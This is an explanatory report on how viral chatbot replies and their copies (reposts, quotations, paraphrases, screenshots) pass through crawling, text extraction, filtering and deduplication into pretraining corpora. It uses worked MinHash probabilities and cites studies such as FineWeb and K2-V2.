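# How viral chatbot outputs reach pretraining corpora: duplicates, deduplication and screenshots

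## Viral chatbot replies, their copies and the path into training data

Developers first train a large language model on a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of text, or of text and images. Much of that text comes from public web pages, which have included chatbot writing since chatbots became widely used in late 2022. Most of this writing attracts little notice, but occasionally a chatbot produces something striking, such as a threat, a declaration of love or a spectacular mistake, and people repost it, quote it, joke about it and share screenshots of it. A reply or transcript that spreads this way is a viral output, and some of its copies end up in the corpora used to train later models.

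A later model may train on a viral output more or fewer times than the number of places it appears online. A thousand screenshots of a chat window would leave almost nothing in a plain-text corpus, and a developer's deduplication software might reduce a thousand word-for-word copies to one. If a thousand news stories each quote two sentences and then discuss them, most may survive deduplication because the full documents have little in common. A single page that stays online for years can also enter the corpus several times, once for each crawl that picks it up.

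### From web page to training text

The leading laboratories do not publish their training corpora, so outsiders cannot check directly what they contain. Even developers who release their models for download often hold back the data. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) give Llama 3 and Mixtral as examples in *The FineWeb Datasets*, and remark that developers often guard their curation choices as trade secrets. Researchers therefore work from open datasets and assume, with varying justification, that the closed pipelines are broadly similar. FineWeb, which Penedo and colleagues built at the AI company Hugging Face, is convenient to follow because they published their code and tested their choices by training small models on different versions of the data.

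The path into training data begins with a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, while many public datasets start from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages that dates back to 2007. Common Crawl releases its pages in periodic snapshots, and the same page can appear in many of them. It had released 100 snapshots by 2024, and the FineWeb dataset draws on 96. If a site blocks the crawler or requires a login, the crawler can't save the page, so the page doesn't reach the later steps.

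The crawler saves HTML, the code from which a browser draws a page, and much of it is menus, scripts and notices. Common Crawl also supplies a ready-made text version, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too much of this clutter, so they used a separate program, trafilatura, to extract the main text from the raw files. They trained otherwise identical models on about 28 billion tokens (typically words or pieces of words) from each version, and the model trained on trafilatura's output did clearly better. This step affects viral outputs because the program estimates which parts of a page are its content and can get this wrong. A transcript in the body of an article will probably be kept, but one that a reader pasted into the comments is more likely to be dropped. A picture of the transcript yields no text unless someone typed a caption or description.

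Next, FineWeb filters out addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, keeps only pages that a language classifier scores at least 0.65 for English, and applies quality and repetition rules from an earlier dataset, MassiveText. This left about 36 trillion tokens from the 96 snapshots. C4, an older dataset, has stricter rules. They discard any page that contains a curly bracket (usually a sign of program code) or a word from a list of bad words, along with every line that does not end in a punctuation mark. When Penedo and colleagues tried the punctuation rule by itself, it removed around 30% of all tokens.

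Rules like these affect viral outputs more than most text. A reply may spread because it is obscene, or because the chatbot got stuck and repeated one phrase forty times, and the filters are designed to catch both traits. A page-level rule then removes the whole page, including whatever its author wrote about the reply. Selecting pages by popularity, by contrast, would favor a page with a much-discussed transcript. As Penedo and colleagues recount, OpenAI built WebText, the training set of GPT-2, from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma (Reddit's tally of votes), and WebText later helped to train the classifier that filtered Common Crawl for GPT-3.

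The builders then remove duplicates, usually with software that compares word sequences and keeps one document from each group of similar ones. They differ in how widely they compare documents. FineWeb's builders settled on comparing documents only within a snapshot, so a page that appears in ten snapshots can stay in the corpus ten times. This step cut their 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, and further filters left 15 trillion in the final dataset.

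The last step is sampling, in which developers decide how much text to draw from each source. They commonly mix web text with books, Wikipedia and research papers. A model typically trains on the resulting mixture once or a few times, though developers can repeat some documents more than others.

The whole path fits into a sum over every copy i of a passage and every snapshot s:

effective exposure = Σᵢ Σₛ c(i,s) · x(i,s) · f(i,s) · d(i,s) · w(i,s)

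Here c is 1 if the crawler saved that copy for that snapshot, and 0 if it did not. Likewise, x, f and d are 1 or 0 depending on whether the passage got through extraction, filtering and deduplication, and w is the number of times the surviving document is used in training. Effective exposure is the number of times the model is trained on the passage. The factors c, x and f depend mostly on the page itself. But d depends on which other copies exist, and so does w if a developer repeats documents according to how many duplicates they had, so one can't estimate the exposure from a thousand copies by multiplying the exposure from one copy by a thousand. The total also depends on whether one counts a passage or a claim, because a page that paraphrases the reply adds only to the claim's exposure.

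### Four kinds of copy, and some awkward cases

A full repost is a page that contains the whole transcript as text, such as a forum thread where someone pasted the conversation, or another site's mirror of that thread. A quotation is a passage copied word for word into an otherwise different page, such as three lines in a newspaper article. A paraphrase retells the reply in other words, such as "the bot threatened to report him". A screenshot copy is an image of the reply on a page that doesn't also contain the reply as machine-readable text.

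Quotations and paraphrases nearly always appear alongside commentary, which includes the reporting, jokes and analysis that people write around them. Commentary is not itself a copy, but it can be many times longer than the copied words, and it brings people's interpretations of the reply into the training data. A single news story may well have a screenshot at the top, a paraphrase in the headline and two quoted sentences further down, so it is safer to classify individual passages than whole pages.

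In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) drew similar lines for old newspaper articles. They counted two articles as duplicates if both came from the same original article, no matter how heavily an editor had cut it or scanning had garbled it. Articles that only shared a quotation, or that covered the same event independently, did not count. This rule draws the line between a full repost and a quotation in about the right place, but viral outputs lead to stranger cases than wire stories do.

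If someone retypes a transcript from a screenshot and makes small errors, the result is still a full repost in content, but to software it is a near-duplicate, a document that shares most of its word sequences with another without being identical to it. Small errors reduce the overlap more than one might expect. Programs often compare runs of five consecutive words, and one wrong word changes up to five such runs. If the typist gets one word in twenty wrong, at random, about 0.95⁵ or 77% of the runs survive. The usual measure of overlap, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct runs that two documents share by the number of distinct runs in either of them, which here gives 0.77 / (2 − 0.77), or roughly 63%. A program with a strict threshold would therefore keep both texts, even though a human reader would call them the same.

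A translated transcript keeps all of the content but hardly any of the wording, so any method that matches words will handle it like a paraphrase. An English-only filter will usually remove it before it is checked for duplicates. The text can still enter an English corpus if someone translates it back into English. Silcock and colleagues list machine translation among the causes of near-duplicates with little word overlap.

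Some users spread a transcript over a thread of, say, ten posts. If one page displays the whole thread, that page is a full repost. If each post has its own page, the web has ten separate quotations, none of which contains the whole exchange, and the crawler may save only six of them.

Parody is the hardest to classify. It keeps the form of the original and can share many of its words, but it changes the content. It fits none of the four kinds because the chatbot never said what the parody says. Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014), in *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, followed a Facebook chain post that began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care". Users turned it into versions about beer, zombies, and being frozen in carbonite because of a debt to Jabba the Hutt. Of the 61,979 people who posted a version that had nothing to do with health care, 93% had a friend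 who had earlier posted one that did. The parodies depended on the original for their audience, so it seems reasonable to classify them as commentary, meaning text about the original that borrows some of its words.

The same researchers found that someone had combined two chain posts, one against bullying and one about a sick child, and that Facebook users then made more than 10,000 exact copies of the result. A web page that collects the year's strangest chatbot replies also combines existing texts. Each reply on it is a quotation, even if it appears in full, because the page as a whole matches no other page.

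### How text changes as people copy it

The available measurements cover text that people wrote, nearly all of it before chatbots were common, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens to a chatbot's reply.

Adamic and colleagues had unusually complete data because Facebook, where two of them worked, has a record of almost every copy. They gathered 4,087 chain posts that users had spread between April 2009 and October 2011, with more than 460 million instances in total. Facebook had no share function yet, so people copied and pasted the text, and some evidently retyped it. The researchers counted a copy as a mutation if it differed from every version that the user's friends had already posted. For the health care post, 11% of copies were mutations and the rest were exact. The most common version alone had more than 470,000 copies.

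Even an 11% chance of a change per copy compounds, because people copy copies. In a chain of ten copies, each with that chance, the original wording would survive to the end only about 31% of the time (0.89¹⁰). The study did find that copies further along a chain differed more from the first version.

They also found that a very simple model, the Yule process, accounts for how popularity is distributed across the versions. Each existing copy is equally likely to produce the next one, and a fixed share of new copies contain a change. When that share is close to zero, the probability that a version ends up with exactly y copies approaches 1/(y(y+1)). Half of all versions then occur once, a sixth occur twice, and a very few have enormous numbers of copies. Among the 123 largest chain posts, 121 fitted a power law, with exponents close to the predicted value of 2. If viral outputs behave similarly,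 a crawl will contain a few wordings with huge numbers of exact copies, which software can find easily, and many versions that occur only once or twice.

Edits also cluster at the beginning and end. On average, four consecutive words from the middle of the leading version survived in 70.2% of the other versions, compared with 59.3% for the first four words and 50.3% for the last four. This is partly because people miss a word when they select text with a mouse, or add a remark before or after it. The memorable middle of a reply should therefore survive copying better than its first and last lines.

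However, the Facebook numbers may apply only partly to chatbot replies. The researchers found their chain posts by searching for instructions such as "copy and paste", and a chatbot's reply does not normally include a request to share it. Today's repost buttons also reproduce text without error. People still copy text by hand on forums and blogs, which have no button for reposting across sites, so the 11% may be informative there.

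People copy quotations less faithfully. MemeTracker, a project that Leskovec, Backstrom and Kleinberg described in 2009, tracks more than 17 million frequently quoted phrases across online news, with about 54% of the mentions on blogs and 46% in news media. In *Memes Online*, Simmons, Adamic and Adar (2011) studied how faithfully people quote, using the part of MemeTracker's data that the project had sorted into clusters, about 310,000 distinct quotations in some 71,000 clusters. They separated reframing, in which a writer trims or extends a quotation, from alteration, in which the words themselves change.

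Their most telling case is a line from Barack Obama's convention speech of August 2008, in which he said that John McCain would not even "follow him to the cave" where bin Laden lived. The wording was wrong in 84% of mentions, often "go to the cave". One or more live bloggers appear to have introduced the error, and most later writers seem to have quoted them instead of the speech. The most common wording of a viral line in a training corpus may therefore not be what the speaker said, and counting copies cannot show whether it is.

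Simmons and colleagues found that blogs reproduced quotations exactly more often than mainstream media did. When blogs changed a quotation, they were somewhat more likely to alter its words, whereas journalists tended to trim or extend it. Quotations grew longer before attention peaked and shorter afterward. The researchers reproduced that pattern with a simulation in which each writer takes an excerpt from either the original or an earlier copy. They then looked at blog posts that quoted New York Times articles directly, where copies of copies play little part. In those posts, the early lengthening disappeared and the later decline was weaker, which supports their explanation.

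Trimming can leave the short form of a quotation far more common than the full one. *Multi-Level Modeling of Quotation Families Morphogenesis* (Omodei, Poibeau and Cointet, 2012) gives an example from the same data. In September 2008 Carly Fiorina, former head of Hewlett-Packard, told a press conference that the Republican party would not stand by while Sarah Palin faced sexist attacks, then spoke of women's outrage at such treatment. Her complete sentence occurs 16 times, a version without the second half occurs 56 times, and there are five other variants. Omodei and colleagues think that one-word changes are often accidental, while heavy cuts are more probably deliberate, meant to direct attention to one part. The data include only quotations with at least five mentions, so they understate the variety. Someone quoting a long chatbot transcript has even more to cut, and people presumably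 choose the most alarming or funniest lines.

Reprinted news articles are the closest human parallel to full reposts. To build their dataset, Silcock and colleagues had annotators review every front-page article from 973 American newspapers on four days between 1930 and 1974 and group the reprints. With further training material, this gave 27,210 articles and 122,876 pairs of duplicates. In the test data, two reprints of the same story shared on average only 23% of their five-word runs, by Jaccard similarity, and 19% of the pairs had no ten-word run in common. Some of the differences arose because local editors cut stories to fit the page. Much of the rest came from errors in optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns a picture of a page into text. Copying and pasting online does not introduce OCR errors, so 23% is surely too low for reposts of a chatbot transcript. It may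 be a better, if pessimistic, guide to text extracted from screenshots by OCR.

Builders of training corpora usually delete the duplicates they find, but duplicates can also be labelled and kept. *Southern Newswires* (2025), a study of wire stories in mid-century newspapers, adapts the method of Silcock and colleagues to give all reprints of a story the same number, and it keeps every local version so that historians can compare them.

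In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017) collected everything that the main French news media put online in 2013, 2.5 million documents, and searched each article for passages identical to earlier coverage of the same event. Only 32.6% of the content was original. More than 73% of the documents about news events contained at least some text from another outlet, much of it from news agencies whose text the outlets had paid to use. But when one article drew on another, it reproduced on average only 9.4% of the content. These figures exclude paraphrase, because the software detected only verbatim text. In a quarter of cases, another outlet carried the story in less than four minutes.

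If newsrooms treat a viral chatbot reply like other news, most press coverage quotes it briefly within commentary, and few articles repost it in full. Whole-document deduplication would tend to keep these pages because they differ enough from one another. They may also share errors, given how the Obama line spread.

### Replies that are public as text from the start

Some chatbot output is public from the start, unlike the familiar viral reply, which a user screenshots from a private conversation and posts. On the social network X, users can put a question to xAI's chatbot Grok in a public thread, and it answers there. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) contains 182,707 such threads from March to early October 2025, with 1,098,394 posts in all. Grok's answers in these threads were already text when they appeared, so nobody had to transcribe them.

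Migliarini and colleagues found that, excluding the post that opens each thread, Grok's posts averaged 38.8 likes and 3.74 reposts, against 54.5 and 4.00 for human posts. Grok's posts did better only in quote posts, where a user shares a post with a comment added. They averaged 0.68 of these against 0.55 for human posts, though the margins of error slightly overlap. These averages are a poor guide to the rare answer that spreads widely.

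The collection also does not establish that any of these threads entered a training corpus. The researchers retrieved the posts through a specialised data service and released only their ID numbers, so anyone who wants the text has to request it from X. A general-purpose crawler may not be able to obtain it.

Other chatbots let a user turn a finished conversation into a public web page with its own address. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects 142,808 conversations from such pages, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. Of these, 102,740 come from ChatGPT and the rest from Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. The researchers found the pages by searching the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages, for addresses in the form that share links take. Since this archive had recorded the addresses, crawlers for training data plausibly found some of them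 too. To read the pages, the researchers ran a script in an automated browser, which had to click a bar to reveal some elements, such as the reasoning that Claude displays before an answer. A crawler that only saves a page's initial code could miss such material.

A shared page is about the best source for an accurate copy, since it holds the complete exchange and anyone can paste from it without retyping. However, a strictly English filter would remove more than a third of the collection, which is 61.8% English and 18.0% Japanese.

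Chatbot replies in the collection average about 1,115 tokens, so a thousand complete copies of one average reply would total about 1.1 million tokens, less than a ten-millionth of FineWeb's 15 trillion. The two projects count tokens slightly differently, but the difference hardly matters at this scale. If a single viral reply affects a later model, the volume of text is unlikely to be the cause, and repetition of the same words or the same claim is a more likely one.

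## How deduplication treats copies of a whole page

If a viral output affects later models through repetition, the effect depends largely on how many copies deduplication removes. Full reposts are the simplest case because the software can compare whole pages. Developers commonly look for pages that have identical text, have the same web address, or share most of their word sequences.

### Identical text and identical addresses

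The method that takes the least computation is exact hashing. A program runs the extracted text of each page through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts always produce the same code and different texts almost never do, so the program compares only the codes and keeps one page for each. The AI company Reflection first used exact hashing when it prepared the training data for its Beam model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), this step reduced 245 billion web pages from Common Crawl and other suppliers to 97 billion.

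Many of the deleted pages were probably repeated crawls of the same page. FineWeb, which kept such copies, gives some idea of how common they are. In the Hugging Face thread *Simple exact deduplication removes 2/3 of data*, the user egor-pakhomov reported that removing identical documents cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 5 trillion, and that removing pages with repeated URLs gave a similar result. This was one user's informal test, but Hugging Face's reply did not dispute the numbers and explained that the copies were kept on purpose.

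Exact hashing removes identical copies of a page, such as exact mirrors and unchanged pages that a crawler saved twice, but it removes few reposts. Changing a single character changes the hash, so two forum pages with the same transcript both stay in the corpus if the extracted text of one includes a username or date that the other lacks.

Some developers use a Bloom filter for the same job. This is a long row of bits, all initially off. For each document, the program uses hash codes to choose a few bits and switches them on. If those bits are all on already, it treats the document as a duplicate. Bloom filters save a lot of memory, but they sometimes reject new documents. In *K2-V2* (2025), a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes using one with a nominal error rate of one in a thousand to reduce 48.83 billion documents to 40.21 billion.

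URL deduplication keeps one document per web address, regardless of the text. It catches repeated crawls even if the page changed slightly, but it misses every repost, because each repost has its own address. It can also discard commentary. Suppose a crawler saves a forum thread on the day someone pastes in a transcript, then again a month later when there are two hundred replies. If the program keeps the earlier version, the replies are lost.

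### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Most pipelines therefore also use MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap. *LSHBloom* (2024) lists GPT-3, Gopher, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the models whose developers applied it. The quantity it estimates is Jaccard similarity, the measure of overlap introduced earlier. If A and B are the sets of five-word sequences in two documents, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

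that is, the shared sequences divided by all the sequences. A text of n words has n − 4 such sequences, provided that none of them repeats.

Computing J directly for every pair is impractical at this scale, since ten billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs. In *FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), comparing every pair in a set of only 3 million Common Crawl pages took five days on a 32-core machine.

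MinHash avoids this problem by using random numbers. A hash function assigns an effectively random number to every five-word sequence, and the program records the lowest number in each document. Every sequence that occurs in A, B or both is equally likely to have the lowest number overall. The two recorded numbers are equal if the sequence with the lowest number occurs in both documents and different if it occurs in only one, so the probability that they are equal is exactly J.

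One agreement is weak evidence that two documents match, so the program repeats this with many hash functions. Penedo and colleagues used 112 for FineWeb, so each document, whatever its length, was reduced to a signature of 112 numbers. They divided the signature into 14 buckets of 8 numbers and counted two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers matched in at least one bucket. A program can find these duplicates by sorting the documents by the numbers in each bucket, without comparing every pair of documents.

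The probability of a match follows directly. Call the similarity of two documents s. All 8 numbers in a given bucket agree with probability s⁸, so the bucket fails to match with probability 1 − s⁸, and all 14 buckets fail with probability (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. This gives

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is about 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 56% at 0.7, 77% at 0.75 and 92% at 0.8. Penedo and colleagues were aiming at documents at least 75% similar, but the curve rises gradually, so the program misses some pairs above that level and matches some below it. RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset, used 9,000 hashes in 450 buckets of 20. With those settings the probability is about 0.04% at a similarity of 0.5, 76% at 0.75 and over 99% at 0.8. Penedo and colleagues accepted the blurrier cut-off because it needs far less computing and storage.

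Many pipelines then check each pair that shares a bucket and discard the false matches, though FineWeb's doesn't. This check can't recover a pair that never shared a bucket. Bore and colleagues ran a standard pipeline, IBM's Data Prep Kit, on the same 3 million pages. It took two hours and found 92% of the near-duplicates that the five-day comparison had found at a similarity of 0.7 or more.

Deduplication often misses retyped text. The transcript with one word in twenty wrong has a similarity of about 0.63 to the original, which gives it only about a 30% chance of matching under FineWeb's settings. The newspaper reprints that Silcock and colleagues collected have an average similarity of 0.23, and at that level the chance is about one in 9,000.

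The length of the sequences also matters. The builders of K2-V2 used sequences of 13 words. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) reports that SlimPajama's builders used the same length, with a similarity threshold of 0.8. At this length, one wrong word can change 13 sequences, and the similarity of the retyped transcript falls to about 0.35. Longer sequences therefore help retyped copies survive deduplication, but they make little difference to pasted copies where someone has added a comment above or below the transcript.

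### The words around the transcript

Whether two pages with the same pasted transcript match depends mainly on what else is on each page. Suppose the transcript is 400 words long, and so has 396 five-word sequences. If each page also has 25 words of its own, perhaps a title and a short remark, it has 25 sequences that the other lacks. The similarity is 396 / (396 + 50), or about 0.89, and a match is nearly certain. With 100 different words on each page, the similarity falls to 396 / (396 + 200), or about 0.66, and the probability of a match falls to about 42%. If two blog posts each print the transcript and then discuss it for another 400 words, their similarity is 0.33, and FineWeb's settings would match them about 0.2% of the time.

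Short replies escape deduplication more easily than long ones because a match depends on the proportion of text that two pages share. If two pages copy the same 60-word reply and each adds 25 words of comment, the probability of a match falls to about 8%. Menus and sidebars that the extraction program fails to remove also count, making pages on different sites look less alike and pages on the same site look more alike.

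These probabilities apply to a single pair of pages. In a large group of reposts, FineWeb's program can also link two pages through a chain of matches. If page A matches page C, and page B also matches C, all three go into one cluster even if A and B do not match each other. The program then keeps one randomly chosen page from each cluster.

Suppose one page holds only the 400-word transcript, as a chatbot's own share page might, and 100 other pages repost it, each adding 100 words of its own. Any two reposts have a 42% chance of matching. But each repost has a similarity of 396/496, or 0.80, to the bare page, which gives it a 92% chance of matching that page. On average, 92 reposts join the bare page's cluster, and one page from that cluster is kept. The other eight reposts match nothing, because two reposts can share a bucket only if all eight of its numbers come from the transcript, and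 any repost with such a bucket also matches the bare page. An average of nine of the 101 pages therefore remain, far fewer than the 42% would suggest. Even without the bare page, most of the reposts would end up in a cluster through their matches with one another.

The same calculation for other amounts of added text gives the following averages.

| Own words on each repost | Similarity of two reposts | Chance that two reposts match | Chance that a repost matches the bare page | Pages left out of 101 |
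|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.89 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 42% | 92% | 9 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 5% | 42% | 59 |
| 400 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 5% | 96 |

If a hundred people each post the same transcript with a one-line joke, deduplication therefore leaves about one copy in a FineWeb snapshot. If each person instead writes a 400-word essay under the transcript, nearly all the copies remain.

The random choice of which page to keep also affects what text surrounds the transcript. In the case with 100 added words, the bare page has about a 1 in 93 chance of being kept, so the remaining transcript will almost always come with somebody's comments.

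Chains can also connect pages that have little in common, such as the first and last versions of a page edited over years. The K2-V2 team examined its clusters and found that the smaller ones often came from such documents, for example a staff list that changed a little each year. Clusters of 1,000 or more documents usually consisted of standard text, such as disclaimers and terms and conditions, so a cluster of a thousand near-identical reposts of a transcript would be unusual.

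### One copy in each snapshot or one in all

Developers have to choose the scope of deduplication, meaning the set of documents the program searches for copies. Global deduplication keeps one copy of a page across all snapshots. FineWeb uses per-snapshot deduplication, which keeps one copy in each snapshot where the page appears.

When reposts are nearly identical, per-snapshot deduplication keeps one copy for each snapshot that contains any of them. A single page saved in 40 snapshots leaves 40 copies. A hundred reposts that all appear in the same week and are gone before the next crawl leave one copy. If the hundred stay online for all 40 snapshots, they also leave 40. Global deduplication would leave one copy in each case.

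Extra reposts still help a little, because a crawler does not save every page every time. If each page had a 30% chance of entering a given snapshot, a single page would be in about 12 of 40 snapshots on average, while at least one of ten reposts would be in about 39. More reposts after that add almost nothing. The program also picks a copy at random in each snapshot, so a model might train on the same transcript 40 times with different people's comments around it.

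Deduplicating each snapshot separately therefore favors pages that stay online longer. A transcript in an article that stays at the same address for a decade may appear in the corpus more times than one that thousands of people repost during a single week, especially if most of them post on sites that later delete old pages.

"Global" can also refer to data sources. *SlimPajama-DC* uses it for deduplication both within and between sources, and notes that most developers at the time deduplicated each source separately because this was simpler and took fewer resources. If a developer deduplicates a web crawl and an archive of forum posts separately before combining them, one copy of a transcript can remain in each, even if deduplication within each is strict.

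### FineWeb's experiments in 2024

Penedo and colleagues expected global deduplication to produce the best training data. They worked through their 96 snapshots from the newest, from late 2023, to the oldest, removing any document that matched one in a newer snapshot and keeping the newer copy. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and shrank the whole dataset to 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on 350 billion of those tokens did little better than one trained on text without any deduplication, and much worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

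To find out why, they compared the text that global deduplication had kept from a 2013 snapshot with the text it had removed. The kept text came to about 31 billion tokens and the removed text to about 460 billion, which they deduplicated separately to get 171 billion. They then trained one model on each part, and the model trained on the removed text was better. When they looked at the text, they found more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages in the kept part.

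A plausible explanation is that good pages tend to stay online or attract copies. By the time the program reached 2013, it had already kept newer versions of many of those pages, and the text that matched nothing was disproportionately junk. Viral outputs would mostly have many copies, whatever their quality.

Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them matched one trained on RefinedWeb. Penedo and colleagues then tried four lighter forms of global deduplication on the 20 trillion tokens, and all four produced worse models. Keeping one document per address cut 71.5% of the tokens and left 5.6 trillion. Keeping one randomly chosen occurrence of every line cut 77.8% and left 4.4 trillion. Removing only repeated lines of at least ten words, then dropping documents with fewer than three sentences, cut 85% and left 2.9 trillion. Removing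 repeated blocks of three lines, with every digit treated as a zero, cut 80.9% and left 3.7 trillion.

The line-based versions could have scattered a reposted transcript across dozens of pages, leaving the full exchange on none of them, because the program keeps one randomly selected copy of each line.

Penedo and colleagues hypothesize that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents that recur in every crawl. They also suggest that further deduplicating clusters of fewer than about 100 documents, roughly the number of snapshots, may do harm. If they are right, developers have little reason to remove the extra copies of a transcript when only a few dozen remain.

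The experiments by Penedo and colleagues are limited evidence about heavy repetition because they used only a small sample of the corpus. A sample of 350 billion tokens is less than 2% of 20 trillion, so a page with one copy in each of the 96 snapshots would appear in it fewer than twice on average. A model trained on the whole corpus would train on that page 96 times. In the researchers' simulation of 100 identical snapshots, nearly every document in a sample of 1 billion tokens is unique, while most documents in a sample of 1 trillion occur several times. Their results show that mild repetition did no measurable harm to models with 1.7 billion parameters, but they don't show what the full amount of repetition would do.

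Replying in a thread on its website, Hugging Face called the copies across snapshots "natural upsampling" and said that repeating a whole, fully deduplicated dataset had worked less well. The commenter egor-pakhomov asked why the company did not release each document once, with a count of its occurrences, so that users could restore the repetition themselves.

### What later pipelines do

The K2-V2 team deduplicated 99 Common Crawl snapshots together with its curated sources, such as Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and Hacker News, so that any repetition in training would be deliberate. It kept one document from each cluster of duplicates and used the cluster's size to help decide how often to repeat that document. It kept curated documents over Common Crawl pages, and recent documents over older ones. If someone pasted a transcript into a Hacker News discussion and the discussion matched a blog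 post, the Hacker News version would stay. Among web pages, the version from the latest crawl would stay, including any corrections or comments people had added by then, provided it was still similar enough to match.

Reflection also removes duplicates across its whole training mixture, but it uses MinHash only to find candidate pairs. For most of these, it then calculates the edit distance, which is the number of words or word pieces it would take to insert, delete or replace to turn one document into the other, relative to their length. Exact hashing had left many near-duplicates. Removing them reduced the web data classified as English from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion, a drop of 53.4%.

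Edit distance and Jaccard similarity can give conflicting results for the same pair of pages. The retyped transcript with one wrong word in twenty has a Jaccard similarity of 0.63, but only 5% of its words need replacing, so it would probably pass the edit-distance check if MinHash had identified it as a candidate match. Reordering a page can have the opposite effect. Suppose a 400-word transcript is split into ten posts of 40 words, and one site displays the newest first. Nearly all the five-word sequences remain intact, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.83, which would usually count as a match in FineWeb. But the edit distance is large because most of the text is in a different place, so the edit-distance check could result in both pages being kept.

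When two documents match, Reflection's program ranks them by source, then by document quality, with fixed rules for breaking ties, and removes the lower-ranked one. Reflection filters its web pages for quality after this step, so if the remaining page fails a filter, no page from its cluster is left, even if some of the deleted pages would have passed. Ranking by quality makes this less likely than choosing at random would. For some very long documents and highly repetitive clusters, the program skips the full edit-distance check and relies on the ranking alone. A transcript reposted an exceptional number of times might be treated this way. Reflection says it accepts some wrong removals to save computing time.

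Limited memory can prevent a developer from comparing documents across the whole corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that global exact deduplication left 12.7 billion documents. The developers then divided these into 32 shards of roughly equal size and ran MinHash deduplication on each shard separately, checking candidate pairs by their exact Jaccard similarity. If documents go into shards at random, a hundred near-identical reposts will occupy about 31 of the 32, and one copy can survive in each. The third step, which removes repeated passages, may reduce the number of surviving copies. After all three steps, the corpus had 9.7 billion documents.

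*DataComp-LM* (2024) shows that deduplicating a dataset in separate shards can leave many duplicates. The researchers ran a single global MinHash pass over each of several finished datasets. Their own imitation of RefinedWeb, which they had deduplicated in 16 shards, still had 2 billion documents, and the global pass marked 45% of them for removal. It found nothing to remove in the official release of RefinedWeb, which they list as a single shard. One deduplication method can also leave many duplicates that another would catch. In Dolma, an open dataset whose builders had used a Bloom filter to find exact matches, the MinHash pass marked 36% of documents for removal, not counting some 600 million empty ones.

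The remaining approach checks paragraphs rather than whole pages. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's pipeline that splits each paragraph into short word sequences and looks them up in one Bloom filter shared by two snapshots from late 2025. The program deletes a paragraph if the filter already contains more than 80% of its sequences, and deletes the whole page if it flags enough of the page's paragraphs. This removed about 34% of the text and left some 398 billion tokens. The researchers point out that a single filter for the sequences from all 116 Common Crawl snapshots would not fit in memory, so a larger corpus would again require shards.

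The program adds only new paragraphs to the filter, so it keeps whichever copy it reads first, regardless of date or quality. FineWeb's settings would almost always keep both blog posts with 400 words of discussion, including the transcript in each. The FLUX pipeline would remove the transcript's paragraphs from the second post, even with discussion around them, and would keep the discussion if enough of the page remained unflagged.

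## Quoted passages and paraphrases on otherwise different pages

Many pages about a viral output reprint only a small part of it, and software that compares whole pages treats them as unrelated. Suppose two 800-word articles share only a 100-word quotation. Each article has 796 five-word sequences, of which 96 occur in both, so their Jaccard similarity is 96 / (796 + 796 − 96), or about 0.06. Under FineWeb's MinHash settings, the probability that they match is about 4 in a billion. A thousand such articles form almost 500,000 pairs, and the chance that even one pair matches is about 0.2%. Deduplication will therefore almost certainly leave all thousand copies of the quotation in the corpus.

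Developers who want to remove repeated quotations have to compare passages instead of pages. This still misses paraphrases that share no long passage with the original, so some developers also compare numerical summaries of each page's meaning.

### Cutting out repeated passages

The usual way to find repeated passages comes from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021). Their program joins all the documents into one long sequence and sorts its suffixes, the stretches of text that start at each position and run to the end. For the word "banana", the sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Suffixes that begin alike end up next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" do, so the program can find every repetition by comparing neighbors. Computation grows only in proportion to the amount of text. If two documents share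 a passage of at least 50 tokens, the program deletes it from one of them and keeps the rest of that document.

The program ignores repeated passages shorter than 50 tokens, or roughly 38 English words. One dataset that Lee and colleagues tested consists of single sentences from news commentary. Ninety percent of these sentences were under 50 tokens, so the program could not have removed those even if another document repeated them in full.

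In C4, 7.18% of all tokens were in a passage of 50 or more tokens that also appeared elsewhere. In RealNews, a collection of articles from news sites, the share was 19.4%. One 61-word passage about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4, although C4's builders had already removed repeated paragraphs. Presumably the words around it varied enough to make each paragraph unique.

Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and had them generate text without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.93% of the tokens in a model's output belonged to a 50-token passage copied from its training data. The share fell to 0.19% when they removed near-duplicate documents before training, and to 0.14% when they removed repeated passages instead.

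If a developer applies this method to the thousand articles above, nearly all of them shrink from 800 words to 700. The method removes the chatbot's words but leaves the sentence that introduces them and the journalist's commentary. A model would then train on hundreds of articles that describe how chilling or funny the reply was but no longer include it.

At most one copy of the quoted words remains. Lee and colleagues describe deleting a shared passage from one of the two documents, which leaves a copy in the other. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) describes the same version of C4 as containing no 50-token string that had occurred more than once before deduplication, which, taken literally, means that every copy was removed. Even if the program keeps one copy, a later filter may reject the page that contains it.

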